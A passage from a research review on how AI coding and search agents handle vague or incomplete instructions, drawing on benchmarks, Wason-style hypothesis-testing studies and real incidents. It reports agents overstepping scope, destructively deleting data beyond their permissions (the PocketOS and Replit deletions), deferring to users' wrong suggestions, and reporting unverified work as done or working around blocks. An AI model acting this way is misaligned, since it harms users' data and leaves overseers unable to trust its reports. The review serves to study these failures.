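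| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 25.3% | 32.2% | 56% | 10.5% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek V4 | 36.8% | 46.3% | 56% | 1.7% |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.4% | 27.0% | 56% | 44.5% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 15.5% | 32.6% | 68% | 31.8% |

The headline range is based only on runs in which the agent acted. As a share of all runs, overstepping ranged from 27.0% to 46.3%. Both ranges also depend on the mix of prompts. The benchmark weights precise and vague wordings equally, but real users may not use them equally often.

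When the request named its target exactly, 9.6% of the agents' actions hit a wrong target. When the request was vaguest and several objects fit the description, 75.1% did, and only 8.6% of actions were safe. Yet the share of runs in which agents acted at all fell only from 70.9% to 59.5%. Vagueness about the intended action did less harm, apparently because agents could often infer the action once they knew its target.

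Some overstepping has little to do with failing to consider other interpretations. Even when the request specified the target exactly, 31.4% of actions exceeded the scope. However, many of those requests were still unclear about the action, and Ji and colleagues concede that the minimal scope is debatable for a few tasks.

Cues about possible damage had almost no effect. Agents acted in 65.5% of runs when the request concerned a contained setting and in 64.0% when it concerned a shared or production system, and their actions were about equally safe. The test was limited because it changed only the wording and compared only two levels of possible damage. The averages also include clear requests, and an agent has little reason to hesitate over a clear instruction to change a production system. But three-quarters of the wordings left the target less than fully specified, so if agents took more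 care when a vague request could do serious damage, the average should still have dropped visibly.

Ji and colleagues suggest that an agent has an obvious question to ask when the target is missing, such as which of three branches the user means, while high stakes do not point to any missing fact. Consistent with this explanation, agents asked steadily more often as the target became vaguer, but not as the possible damage grew. How often they asked also depended on the harness, as in AM-Bench. Codex-5.1-mini asked three times as often in OpenAI's Codex harness as in OpenCode, where it more often stopped after describing a plan.

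### When a simulated user can answer

Several other benchmarks give the agent someone to ask. *AMBIG-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used 500 reports of software problems. GPT-4o rewrote each report as a short summary, mostly by stripping out code and error messages. Agents then tried to fix the problem when given the full report, the summary alone, or the summary and a simulated user who had read the full report.

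Agents that could consult the user had success rates up to 74% higher than agents given only the summary. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Haiku 3.5 reached up to 80% of the success rate they had with full reports, and the newer Claude Sonnet 4 reached 61%. In these tests, Vijayvargiya and colleagues had to instruct the agents to consult the user, because the agents almost never did so otherwise. In a separate test where asking was optional, Qwen 3 Coder asked no questions in its first three turns, even after being told that questions were critical to success.

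The simulated user also knew which files needed changing, which someone reporting a bug often wouldn't. Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 59.5% of problems when it got this information and 37.9% when it didn't. But it got the information for only 9% of problems, so the user's extra knowledge explains little of that model's improvement.

Pu and colleagues built LHAW, a set of 285 incomplete tasks, by removing details from tasks in three existing benchmarks. On one of them, MCP-Atlas, Claude Opus 4.5 solved every complete task at least once in three attempts. It solved 47% when details were removed, and 78% when it also had a tool for asking a simulated user questions. On the office tasks of TheAgentCompany, the tool added 4 to 7 points for the five models tested. On the programming tasks of SWE-Bench Pro, it added 22 points for GPT-5.2 and none for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which asked questions in only 11%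 of runs.

The gap between 78% and 100% on MCP-Atlas probably exaggerates what Opus 4.5 failed to recover. Pu and colleagues kept only tasks that Opus 4.5 and two other models could solve within three attempts, so the selection guaranteed a perfect score on the complete tasks. Some of those successes will have been lucky, and another three attempts might have failed. On SWE-Bench Pro, where they selected tasks by a similar rule, the three models used for selection had baselines between 88% and 96%. GPT-5.2 reached 91% with the user's help, slightly above its 88% baseline.

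The agents adjusted to what they were told about the user. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions across 300 runs when its instructions described a supervisor waiting to help, and 124 when they described a busy executive. The supervisor's answers raised its average progress on the tasks by 25.6 points, and the executive's answers raised it by 16.7.

In LHAW and Ambig-SWE, the gap is in the request from the start. In *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?* (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), most gaps come to light during the work. Its 300 tasks contain 1,131 "blockers", with three to five in each task. Blockers are missing, ambiguous or contradictory details that the agent needs. In one database task, the user wants a count of "quick" pit stops in motor races, but nothing defines "quick". Claude Opus 4.6 found 63% of the blockers in the database tasks when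 it could explore the data, but 11% when it had to ask its questions without exploring.

Four leading models solved 86–91% of the database tasks and 64–88% of the programming tasks within three attempts when they were given every detail. When they had to decide for themselves what to ask, the best model solved 38% of the database tasks and 12% of the programming tasks.

This collapse happens partly because an agent has to resolve every blocker to pass, so it can find most of the blockers and still fail most of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.6, the best model on the database tasks, found 62% of the blockers there. If it had an independent 62% chance of finding each of four blockers, it would find all four in about 15% of attempts, and would have about a 38% chance of doing so at least once in three attempts.

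Elfeki and colleagues also had a model classify more than 3,600 failures, and found that some agents overlook a gap in their instructions while others notice it and carry on. GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.3 Codex mostly acted on false beliefs without any sign of doubt, and having someone to ask barely changed how they failed. Claude Opus 4.6 often wrote that it was stuck. In 45% of the failures that the classifier attributed to poor alignment with the task, Claude recognized the problem in its reasoning and submitted its work anyway. Getting better at noticing gaps might help the GPT models, but it would do little for an agent that notices a problem and submits its work anyway.

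DiscoBench, Tao and colleagues' set of search questions with planted ambiguities and errors, let agents question a user in every condition. It therefore measures the effect of a warning about ambiguity, not the effect of having a user to ask. Without the warning, the best agent answered 43.1% of the questions correctly. For the ten models tested both ways, the warning raised average accuracy only from 28.6% to 33.7%, even though they became much better at deciding when to ask. Claude Opus 4.7 asked almost twice as many questions after the warning, but its accuracy fell from 39.8% to 38.9%. Evidently, an agent can ask about the right step and still go wrong in a later search.

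### Requirements that users leave unsaid

People also leave out things they would be surprised to have to mention. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026), in *Implicit Intelligence*, wrote 205 scenarios of this kind, based on actions available on an iPhone. In one, a user asks an agent to turn on Do Not Disturb during a medical appointment, but would still want emergency contacts to get through. Another user asks it to delete old documents to free up space, and expects it to spare active projects and files with no backup. A third asks it to forward an email thread to a new vendor, and expects it to leave out the internal comments about pricing.

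Here the agent should often find the relevant facts itself instead of asking the user, for example by checking whether a file has a backup before deleting it. The benchmark therefore tests whether an agent thinks to look for requirements the request doesn't mention. The best of 16 models, GPT-5.2 Pro, met every requirement in 48.3% of scenarios.

This figure does not measure how often agents disappoint users in ordinary use, because Sirdeshmukh and Wetter revised draft scenarios until a leading model failed them. They kept only scenarios that at least one leading model failed and at least one passed, which shows that the requirements are discoverable. Reviewers also had to agree that users would expect these requirements, which matters because some are debatable. For example, someone who turns on Do Not Disturb may simply want silence.

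### How well the designs hold up

All the benchmarks that remove text use the removed text to define the right answer. This is reasonable when no guess would do, but it can count a sensible default as a failure. Suppose an agent treats pit stops of under 25 seconds as quick and states that threshold when it reports the count. The user could correct it in a few words, but Elfeki and colleagues would fail the agent unless 25 seconds happened to be the hidden threshold. They reduced this problem by removing only details that an agent could neither find nor guess, and by keeping only tasks that models passed at most 5% of the time without asking. But this makes an agent that doesn't ask almost certain to fail, so the scores don't measure how often a good default would satisfy a real user.

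This objection applies less to what agents did before any scoring. Ji and colleagues found that agents acted in 59.5% of runs with the vaguest targets, and that result does not depend on which object the user had in mind. The same is true of Huang and colleagues' finding that agents seldom ask about constraints. Requests with missing constraints contained little to prompt a question, so the ambiguous versions make the better comparison. Even in those, agents asked about constraints less than half as often as about goals (5.8% versus 13.2%).

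The simulated users are more helpful than real people in some ways and less helpful in others. They know the answer, reply at once and never change their minds, and Vijayvargiya and colleagues warn that theirs may be more cooperative than real people. But some withhold information that a colleague might volunteer. Elfeki and colleagues' simulated user replies "irrelevant question" unless the agent asks about a registered blocker, and Pu and colleagues' answers only questions about the details they removed. How much these users helped is therefore a poor prediction of how much real teams would help. A safer conclusion is that having someone to ask isn't enough, because agents with a reliable source of answers often left it unused or asked about the wrong things.

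The sizes of these drops depend partly on how the tasks were selected. Pu and colleagues chose the MCP-Atlas tasks so that agents could not solve half of them without the missing detail, which partly explains the fall from 100% to 47%. None of these benchmarks can measure how often ordinary instructions have gaps that matter. The comparison between complete and incomplete versions of the same task is still valid, though, and several teams using different models and tasks found that agents that can do a job often fail at it, or do it in a way the user would have forbidden, when part of the instruction is missing.

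Gaps made by deleting text may also differ from the gaps that people leave. Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that real reports that reviewers had judged incomplete contained more error messages, code and half-finished sentences than the team's own summaries. An agent working from a real report would have more clues to the missing details, but less reason to suspect that anything was missing, because a report full of error messages looks complete.

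## Do agents test rival explanations of an unfamiliar environment?

An agent can fill some gaps in its knowledge without asking anyone by running experiments, but how much it learns depends on what it tries. Suppose an agent finds a clean-up script in a repository and guesses that it deletes only merged branches. The agent runs the script on three merged branches, and all three disappear. This result fits the guess, but it would also fit a script that deletes every branch it receives. Running the script on a disposable unmerged branch would tell the two apart.

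### Tests that cannot fail

The classic experiment on this problem comes from Wason (1960), *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*. Wason told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fit a simple rule. To discover the rule, the students proposed other sets of three numbers and wrote down their reasons, and Wason told them whether each set fit. He asked them to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident of it. The correct rule was any three numbers in increasing order.

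Six students announced the correct rule at their first attempt, 22 announced a wrong one, and one never announced a rule. The most common wrong answer was that the numbers increase by two. A student with this guess might try 8, 10, 12 and then 20, 22, 24. Such tests can't reveal the mistake, because any numbers that increase by two are also in increasing order. Getting a "no" doesn't necessarily help either, since a set like 6, 4, 2 breaks both the rule and the guess. To discover the mistake, the student has to try a set that breaks the guess but fits the rule, such as 1, 4, 9.

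Wason divided the number of sets that contradicted a student's stated reasons by the number that fit them. This ratio averaged 1.79 for the students who were right the first time and 0.24 for those who were wrong. The successful students also proposed more sets before announcing a rule (an average of 8.0, against 3.7), so they may have been more cautious. Students did not always abandon a rule after learning it was wrong. In just over half the cases, the next set a student proposed still fit the rule Wason had rejected, and three students announced the same rule again in different words.

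Many psychologists took this as evidence of confirmation bias, a tendency to look for support for what one already believes. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, objected that trying cases one expects to fit, which they call positive testing, is often a good way to find a mistake. It failed in Wason's experiment because the students' guess was narrower than the rule. For someone who guesses "increasing by two", other rules that allow 2, 4, 6 would give different results:

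| True rule | The guess is | Tests that can expose the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Increasing numbers | Too narrow | Only sets that break the guess, such as 2, 4, 7 |
| Three even numbers | Partly right | Sets that fit the guess (1, 3, 5) and sets that break it (4, 6, 2) |
| Consecutive even numbers | Too broad | Only sets that fit the guess, such as 1, 3, 5 |

Klayman and Ha also worked out which kind of test is more likely to expose a mistake when nobody knows how the guess relates to the truth. Suppose a share p of all cases has some property, and the guess picks out an equally large share. The guess then wrongly includes exactly as many cases as it wrongly leaves out. But the wrongly included cases lie within the small group that the guess picks out, while the omitted ones are scattered among everything else. Therefore

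P(mistake exposed by a positive test) / P(mistake exposed by a negative test) = (1 − p) / p

For a disease that affects 1% of people, this ratio is 99. A doctor with a theory about who gets the disease would learn far more by examining people who should be ill according to the theory than people who should be healthy. The calculation doesn't apply to Wason's students, because their guess covered far fewer sets than the rule did. But people usually can't tell whether their guess is too narrow or too broad, and a person or agent that runs only one kind of test will never detect one of these two mistakes.

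### Language models and the number game

*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on a version of Wason's task, counting three Qwen3 models twice because they ran with and without step-by-step reasoning. Each game began with three numbers that fit four rules, one of which was the hidden rule. For example, −9, 55, −71 are all odd, have mixed signs, include a multiple of 3, and have the largest number in the middle. In each of 45 rounds, the model guessed the rule, proposed a new set of numbers and learned whether the set fit the hidden rule. It succeeded if any of its guesses was correct.

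Every model ran more tests that fit its own guess than tests that did not. The ratio of tests that did not fit to tests that did ranged from 0.14 to 0.72. Success rates ranged from 6% for the smallest Qwen3 model without reasoning to 73% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and models with higher ratios tended to succeed more often.

Jhaveri and colleagues then tried two prompts that psychologists had developed for people. "Think in opposites" tells the model to pick a feature of the last example and try a set with the opposite feature. The "dual-goal" prompt asks for two rules at once, one for sets called DAX, which fit the hidden rule, and one for sets called MED, which don't. According to Klayman and Ha, people given this version treat the two rules as separate guesses and look for examples of each, which leads them to try sets they would otherwise have ignored. Simple averages across the models show how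 the prompts worked:

| Models | Prompt | Success | Ratio of guess-breaking to guess-fitting tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six with reasoning | Ordinary | 42% | 0.30 |
| | Think in opposites | 55% | 0.46 |
| | Dual-goal | 57% | 0.65 |
| Five without reasoning | Ordinary | 19% | 0.44 |
| | Think in opposites | 25% | 0.50 |
| | Dual-goal | 13% | 0.46 |

Jhaveri and colleagues highlight an improvement from 42% to 56%, which is the average effect of the two prompts on the models with reasoning. Without reasoning, most models did worse when looking for two rules at once, perhaps because they had more to keep track of and couldn't work through it first.

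Switching on reasoning in the three Qwen3 models raised their success rates by 8 to 15 percentage points, but their ratios fell from between 0.35 and 0.72 to between 0.14 and 0.19. Reasoning must therefore have helped with something other than choosing tests that break the guess, most likely with working out which rules the results still allowed.

The ratio is also an imperfect measure of bias, for the reason Klayman and Ha gave. Some of the hidden rules were narrow, such as "all three numbers are cubes", and a model whose guess is too broad can discover the error only by testing a set that fits the guess. Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge this objection but consider their rules generally broad enough. The opposites prompt also tells models to test sets that contradict their guess, so a higher ratio may show only that they followed the instruction. The rise in success is better evidence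 that the prompt helped.

Models can also learn this habit through training. Jhaveri and colleagues recorded how two Qwen3 models chose tests under the opposites prompt, then trained the same models to choose tests that way without the prompt. The trained models did better on number rules they had not seen and on a different puzzle, working out which objects switch on a machine. The smaller model also got better at correcting its mistakes in mathematics. With up to five more attempts at each problem it got wrong, it eventually solved 60% of one set of competition problems, up from 33% before training. The larger model's gains in mathematics were too small to distinguish from chance.

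### Games without instructions

In Wason's task, the player knows what a test consists of and what kind of answer to look for. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of 135 turn-based games from the ARC Prize Foundation, comes without instructions, so the player has to discover what each action does and what counts as winning.

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 recorded runs by two models that did very poorly at these games. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. The scores measure efficiency rather than the share of games won. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, each level's score is the square of the ratio of human actions to model actions, so a model that takes 100 actions where a person needs 10 earns 1% for that level.

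To find out what went wrong, ARC Prize wrote a correct strategy for each game, used coding agents to compare it with the models' reasoning, and checked the findings by hand. It reports three common patterns.

In the most common failure, a model learned what an action did but not what it was for. In the game cd82, the player has to reproduce a target picture by turning a container the right way and then dipping it in paint. Opus 4.7 had worked out by its fourth step that one action rotated the container, and by its sixth that another poured or dipped paint, but it never combined the two facts into a plan.

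Models also mistook new games for familiar ones. GPT-5.5 treated the game cd82 as a falling-sand simulation or as Flood-It, a puzzle about spreading colors across a board. It then used its actions to test features of those games that cd82 didn't have.

Finally, a model could win a level without understanding it. In ka59, Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 actions while acting on the wrong theory that a click teleported its character. The second level required the player to match shapes and push them, but Opus concluded that it should click each target to fill it, and it never recovered. Like a "yes" from Wason, the first win fit both the wrong theory and the right one. To tell them apart, Opus needed an action for which they predicted different results, but it could finish the first level without finding one.

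The two models tended to fail in opposite ways. Opus 4.7 usually settled on a theory quickly and acted on it even when it was wrong. GPT-5.5 considered a wider range of ideas and was more likely to state the right one, but it seldom committed to any. In ka59, it correctly identified two target outlines and a second character it could switch to, but failed to use them in a plan. A prompt to look for other explanations might therefore help a model like Opus 4.7, whereas GPT-5.5 had already thought of the right explanation and needed a test to rule out the others.

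This contrast is less certain than the scores. ARC Prize doesn't report how often each pattern occurred. The scored runs also didn't show GPT-5.5's reasoning, so ARC Prize took it from separate runs designed to make the model describe how it interpreted the game. Asking for this description could lead a model to list more interpretations than it would otherwise consider.

### How much of the problem was memory?

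Newer models soon did much better. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported a score of 30.2% in July, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* later reported 62.7% with the standard harness. Astra's score rose to 99.9% with a harness that preserved its reasoning from one action to the next and summarized long histories instead of cutting them. With this harness and maximum reasoning effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

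By November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%. Some smaller or cheaper models from the same autumn still scored very low, including Claude Haiku 5.5 (2.8%) and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (5.8%).

The difference between Astra's two scores raises the possibility that earlier models failed largely because they couldn't remember what they had worked out. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had made this argument about GPT-5.6 Sol in July. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and kept only its moves and brief notes. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest parts. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and summarized the history instead of cutting it, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3%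 to 38.3%. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48%.

OpenAI sells access to its models with these settings, so it has a commercial interest in the result, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra showed an even larger gain. But the squared score makes such gains look bigger than they are. A model can triple its score on levels it already completes by using about 40% fewer actions. OpenAI also reports only the combined effect of the two changes, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from preserving the reasoning.

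Better memory closed less than a third of the gap between GPT-5.6 Sol's original score and 100%, but nearly all of the gap for Astra. With the standard harness, Astra's score ranged from 17.5% at low effort to 62.7% at maximum effort, depending on how much it reasoned before each action. With its reasoning preserved, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting, so much of the extra effort had probably gone into working out the same things again.

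Lost memory explains GPT-5.5's behavior better than Opus 4.7's. A model that can't recall why it rejected an idea may well return to it a few moves later, as GPT-5.5 did when it kept comparing one game about reflections to Tetris, Frogger and Pong. Opus 4.7 instead kept its wrong theory about ka59 from one level to the next. Poor memory could still have contributed if Opus's notes recorded the theory but not the evidence for it or doubts about it. Rerunning both models with their reasoning preserved would test this directly, but neither ARC Prize nor OpenAI reports doing so.

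Some evidence suggests that Astra checks its theories. When ARC Prize let it write and run code during a maze game with guards, it built a model of the game and a program that compared the model's predictions with what happened. Such checks reveal only false predictions about actions the player takes, so they don't show that a theory is too narrow unless the player also tries something that shouldn't work according to the theory.

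Wrong theories are easier to detect in these games than in real work. An action always has the same effect in the same situation, and the game reports when the player completes a level, so a theory that is wrong about something important will eventually leave the player stuck. ARC Prize acknowledges that such closed games don't represent the complexity of the real world. A command on a shared server may fail today because of a network fault and work tomorrow. If a user's request leaves out a constraint, an agent can violate that constraint and still think it completed the task successfully. Agents at work also often start with someone else's theory, while players of these games have to form their own.

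### Starting from a wrong answer

In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) tested what happens when a user suggests a wrong answer. They wrote small collections of documents about fictional people and events so that models couldn't rely on memorized facts. In each collection, some documents supported the correct answer and others a wrong one. An agent could make up to eight calls to search the collection or open a document. In one condition, it received only a question, such as who wrote a certain set of tables. In another, the user also suggested a wrong answer, said they weren't sure about it, and asked the agent to check.

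The table shows the effect of the wrong suggestion, in percentage points. "Opposing documents" are those that support the correct answer.

| Model | Fall in accuracy | Fall in runs that found an opposing document | Fall in runs that opened one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 55.5 | 55.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 41.0 | 42.5 |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 9.5 | 32.5 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 0.5 | 7.0 |
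| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 |

Xiao and Yu found no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Sonnet 5 or Claude Opus 5. They excluded Claude Fable 5 because too many of its responses were missing.

The models that lost accuracy did so at different points in their search. The two GPT-5.6 models often never found the evidence against the user's suggestion. Luna tended to include the suggested name in its queries, which is another example of positive testing. Searching for a person's name is a natural way to check a claim about them, but the search tool then returned documents containing that name, and documents about the true author may not mention it. A search tool that matched meaning rather than keywords might have returned those documents too, so the tool may account for part of the effect.

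Qwen3-Next usually found documents that contradicted the user's wrong suggestion but often did not open them. Haiku 4.5, GLM-5 and MiniMax M2.5 generally opened them but still gave wrong answers more often than they did without the suggestion. MiniMax gave the user's wrong answer in about 45% of the runs where it had opened a contradicting document, although this figure may include some answers that only mentioned the wrong name.

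Xiao and Yu then told the agents to search for evidence against their leading hypothesis before answering. Accuracy rose by 23.0 points for Qwen3-Next, which also opened opposing documents 22.5 points more often. GLM-5 improved by 30.1 points while opening hardly any more documents, so the instruction must have changed how it used what it read. MiniMax opened opposing documents 7.0 points more often but became 10.5 points less accurate. Getting an agent to read opposing documents is therefore not enough if it weighs evidence poorly.

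These results may reflect sycophancy, a model's tendency to defer to the user, rather than confirmation bias. When Xiao and Yu asked agents to state their own hypothesis before searching, the effects were smaller and less consistent than those of a user's wrong suggestion, as would be expected if deference were part of the cause. But the comparison is imperfect because the agents' own hypotheses differed from the user's in content and were sometimes correct.

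The same study gives a reason to be careful about preserving an agent's history. Xiao and Yu inserted ten earlier searches that followed a false trail into the agents' records and measured how often the agents switched to a more productive line of search. Qwen3-Next switched in 23.5% of runs with the false trail, 87% with an equally long record of irrelevant searches, and 100% when it started fresh. In seven other models, the false trail reduced switching by between 3.6 and 17.4 percentage points compared with the irrelevant record. It made no difference whether the record described the searches as the agent's own work or someone else's.

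This doesn't contradict the ARC-AGI-3 results, because the agents had different information in memory. Astra kept its reasoning, which could include its reasons for abandoning an idea. Xiao and Yu's agents saw only a list of searches and results, with nothing to indicate that this line of searching had been unproductive.

### Overlooking unexpected evidence

An agent may also come across evidence it wasn't looking for, such as a sign of a better way to do its task. Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, tested this by leaving complete solutions in the environments of three benchmarks. In two of them, which involve terminal commands and software repairs, the solution was a file named `solution.sh` in the agent's working directory. In the third, AppWorld, where agents use simulated phone and email apps, it was an extra command described as returning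 the complete solution.

On the terminal tasks, three models came across the file in 79–81% of runs but read, ran or otherwise used it in only 37–50%. The gap was widest in AppWorld, where gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, saw the command's description in 97.5% of runs but called the command in 0.5%. Obvious names didn't help. On the software benchmark, gpt-oss-120b used the file in 7% of runs when its name, in capitals, labelled it as the solution to this specific task and included an instruction to read it first.

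An agent might have a good reason to leave such a file alone, such as suspecting a trap or regarding copying the answer as cheating. Engländer and colleagues had another model read what two of the agents wrote in runs where they came across a solution and did not use it. The model found no run in which an agent expressed suspicion, and at most 5% in which an agent said it preferred its own approach. In half of these runs on the terminal tasks, gpt-oss-120b never mentioned the solution, and in another 45% it mentioned the solution and moved on. On the software tasks, both agents failed to mention the solution in more than 96% of such runs. The analysis covers only what the agents wrote, so training could still have taught them to avoid answer keys without commenting on them.

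Other results suggest that the agents mostly failed to connect the file with their task. When the researchers interrupted gpt-oss-120b as it came across the file and asked it whether anything it had seen might be relevant, its use of the file rose from 37% to 53%. It also used the file more often with more reasoning, from 11% at the lowest reasoning setting to 37% at the highest. However, it used the file slightly less often when it kept its earlier reasoning from one step to the next. Better memory may matter less here than in the ARC-AGI-3 games because the agent seldom reasoned about the file and so had little to remember.

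Giving agents an extra tool for editing files made them less likely to use the solution, even though the tool generally improved their results on the software tasks. Engländer and colleagues suggest that agents with a dedicated editor start editing immediately, while agents with only a command line have to look around first. This resembles GPT-5.5's mistake in cd82, where it played in a familiar way instead of finding out how the game worked.

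Few real tasks come with a hidden answer, so it matters more whether paying attention to surprises helps with ordinary work. On the terminal tasks without planted solutions, gpt-oss-120b succeeded in 40.0% of attempts with a basic prompt and 44.5% when instructed to explore first and investigate every file it found. This modest gain can't have come from copying answers. Engländer and colleagues also tried three ways of training models to respond to unexpected information, including removing and restoring files while the agent worked, but none made the agents more likely to use what they found.

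## What do failures in real use show?

Experimenters know which detail they left out of a task. After an accident in ordinary use, people have to work out what the agent overlooked by looking at the commands it ran, statements by the companies involved and sometimes the agent's own explanation. All three are available for a widely reported deletion in April 2026.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. It stored its data with Railway, a hosting company, and used a coding agent from Cursor that ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The AI Incident Database dates the agent's deletion of PocketOS's production data to April 24. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described the deletion the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

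The agent was working on a routine task in the staging environment, where developers test changes before customers use them. It ran into a credential mismatch, a conflict in the login details that programs use, and decided to fix it by deleting a volume, the unit of storage in which Railway keeps a database. It searched for an access token, which works like a password for programs, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane's team had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know that it also allowed deletions. The agent then sent Railway a single command containing the volume's ID, and Railway's system carried it out without asking for confirmation. The command deleted the production database, which held the customers' live data, in nine seconds.

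The volume's backups disappeared too, because Railway kept them in the same volume. The newest copy PocketOS could restore was three months old. The next morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild the records from payment histories, calendars and emails.

Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reports that Railway later recovered the data, apparently in full, and Crane announced the recovery on April 27. Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable, and that the company also keeps disaster backups at another site.

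Some parts of this history have much better support than others:

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| The agent deleted a production volume using a token it had found | Crane and Railway, who publish the same command |
| The token gave access to far more than the work required | Crane and Railway |
| Nobody had asked for a deletion | Crane; Railway repeats it |
| The agent was working in staging and ran into a credential mismatch | Crane |
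| The agent thought the deletion would affect only staging | The agent's later explanation |
| The agent didn't check the volume's ID or read Railway's documentation | The agent's later explanation |

A full log of the session could confirm the last claim, since it would include any checks the agent made, but it might not settle the claim about what the agent thought.

### The agent's explanation

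When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it replied that it had guessed that deleting a staging volume would affect only staging, and that it hadn't checked whether the environments shared the volume's ID. Ticong (2026) based the headline *Claude Wiped a Database in 9 Seconds After ‘Guessing Instead Of Verifying’* on the agent's statement "I guessed instead of verifying".

This sounds like an admission of a silent assumption, but it could describe two different mistakes. The agent may have confused the production volume with a separate staging volume. Or both environments may have shared one volume, in which case the agent found the volume it was looking for but misjudged what else depended on it. Identifying the target more carefully would prevent only the first mistake.

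The explanation also doesn't show whether the agent ever considered that production might be at risk. The word "guessed" suggests that it knew it was uncertain, but "I didn't check" would be equally true if the possibility had never occurred to it. An agent could have written the same reply after overlooking the danger, noticing it and carrying on, or judging it too unlikely to matter.

The agent wrote this reply after the deletion, when asked for an explanation. By then the conversation probably contained its command, its instructions and the news that production data was gone. A language model can write a plausible explanation from this material even if it doesn't match what produced the command. The model can reread any reasoning the harness saved, but it has no written record of its internal activity at the time.

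Parts of the agent's reply seem to come straight from its instructions. The agent first quotes a rule in capital letters against guessing, then admits that it guessed. It also quotes a rule against destructive commands in git, the software that manages code repositories, and says that deleting a volume is far worse. Read literally, the git rule doesn't cover storage volumes. An agent that considered the rule before acting might have decided that it didn't apply, or might have thought of its broader purpose and stopped. In its reply, the agent interprets the rule broadly, but that doesn't show that it had this interpretation in mind when it sent the command.

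An earlier case should be read with the same caution. Fortune (2025) reports that Replit's coding agent deleted data on more than 1,200 executives during a freeze meant to prevent changes. The agent later said it had panicked when its queries returned nothing. People often explain mistakes this way, so a model trained on human writing could easily give this explanation even if nothing like panic caused the deletion. The case is also a poor example of underspecification, because the agent had explicit instructions not to proceed without human approval.

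Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a later model than the one PocketOS used, gives another reason to doubt such accounts. A system card is a developer's report on its tests of a model. Anthropic found a surprising number of cases in which Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure about. The model also often said it couldn't introspect reliably, although that statement is itself a self-report.

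Abdelwahab explains the PocketOS deletion differently, saying that an agent's interpretation of its task can drift and that agents often misunderstand the difference between staging and production. This is plausible, but it is inferred from the outcome. Railway had a reason to emphasize the agent's part in the accident, and Crane had a reason to emphasize the failings of Railway and Cursor. Neither account includes the agent's reasoning from before the deletion. Investigators could test the explanations if they had that reasoning and reran the agent in a copy of the environment where the volume was clearly labeled as production. If the agent usually stopped when it saw the label, missing information about the volume would be a likely cause of the deletion.

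### A similar deletion with another cause

In July 2026, several users reported that GPT-5.6 had deleted their files. According to Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI, quoted in Willison (2026), this happened most often when the agent had full access to the computer without a sandbox (a restricted area that limits what a program can change). The agent tried to set up a temporary folder by changing `$HOME`, the variable that stores the location of the user's main folder, and deleted the main folder by mistake.

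The Decoder connects these deletions to OpenAI's warning that the model may take destructive actions instead of asking the user. But according to Sottiaux, the agent had identified the right folder and made an error in carrying out its plan. Both execution errors and misread instructions can lead an agent to delete users' files, so an accidental deletion alone doesn't show that the agent misread its instructions.

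### What developers disclose

Developers can examine far more sessions than the few that become news. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reviewed 886 everyday uses of a nearly final version of the model by its own staff. Claude searched the records for problems and grouped them, and Anthropic published examples from five groups:

| Problem | Cases | Share of 886 uses |
|---|---|---|
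| Stated an unverified guess as fact | 41 | 4.6% |
| Reported work as done or verified when it wasn't | 16 | 1.8% |
| Worked around a block instead of stopping | 9 | 1.0% |
| Ignored an explicit instruction, format rule or required step | 4 | 0.5% |
| Invented important details it had never observed | 3 | 0.3% |

Unverified guesses are the largest of the five groups shown. They may not be the most common problem overall, because Anthropic chose its examples partly for severity, breadth and ease of understanding.

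In one of the 41 cases, Claude reported that a new software release it was monitoring looked healthy. It had searched for only one type of error, while 77,000 errors of another type accumulated under different names. Like testing a clean-up script only on merged branches, this check could not tell a healthy release from one failing in another way.

In another case, Claude reported a security flaw in which one customer's requests might use another customer's credentials. When the user questioned this, Claude found that the session it had created to test the flaw contained no activity, and it called its earlier wording dishonest. The empty session is good evidence that Claude never ran the test, but it doesn't establish whether Claude knew this when it wrote the report.

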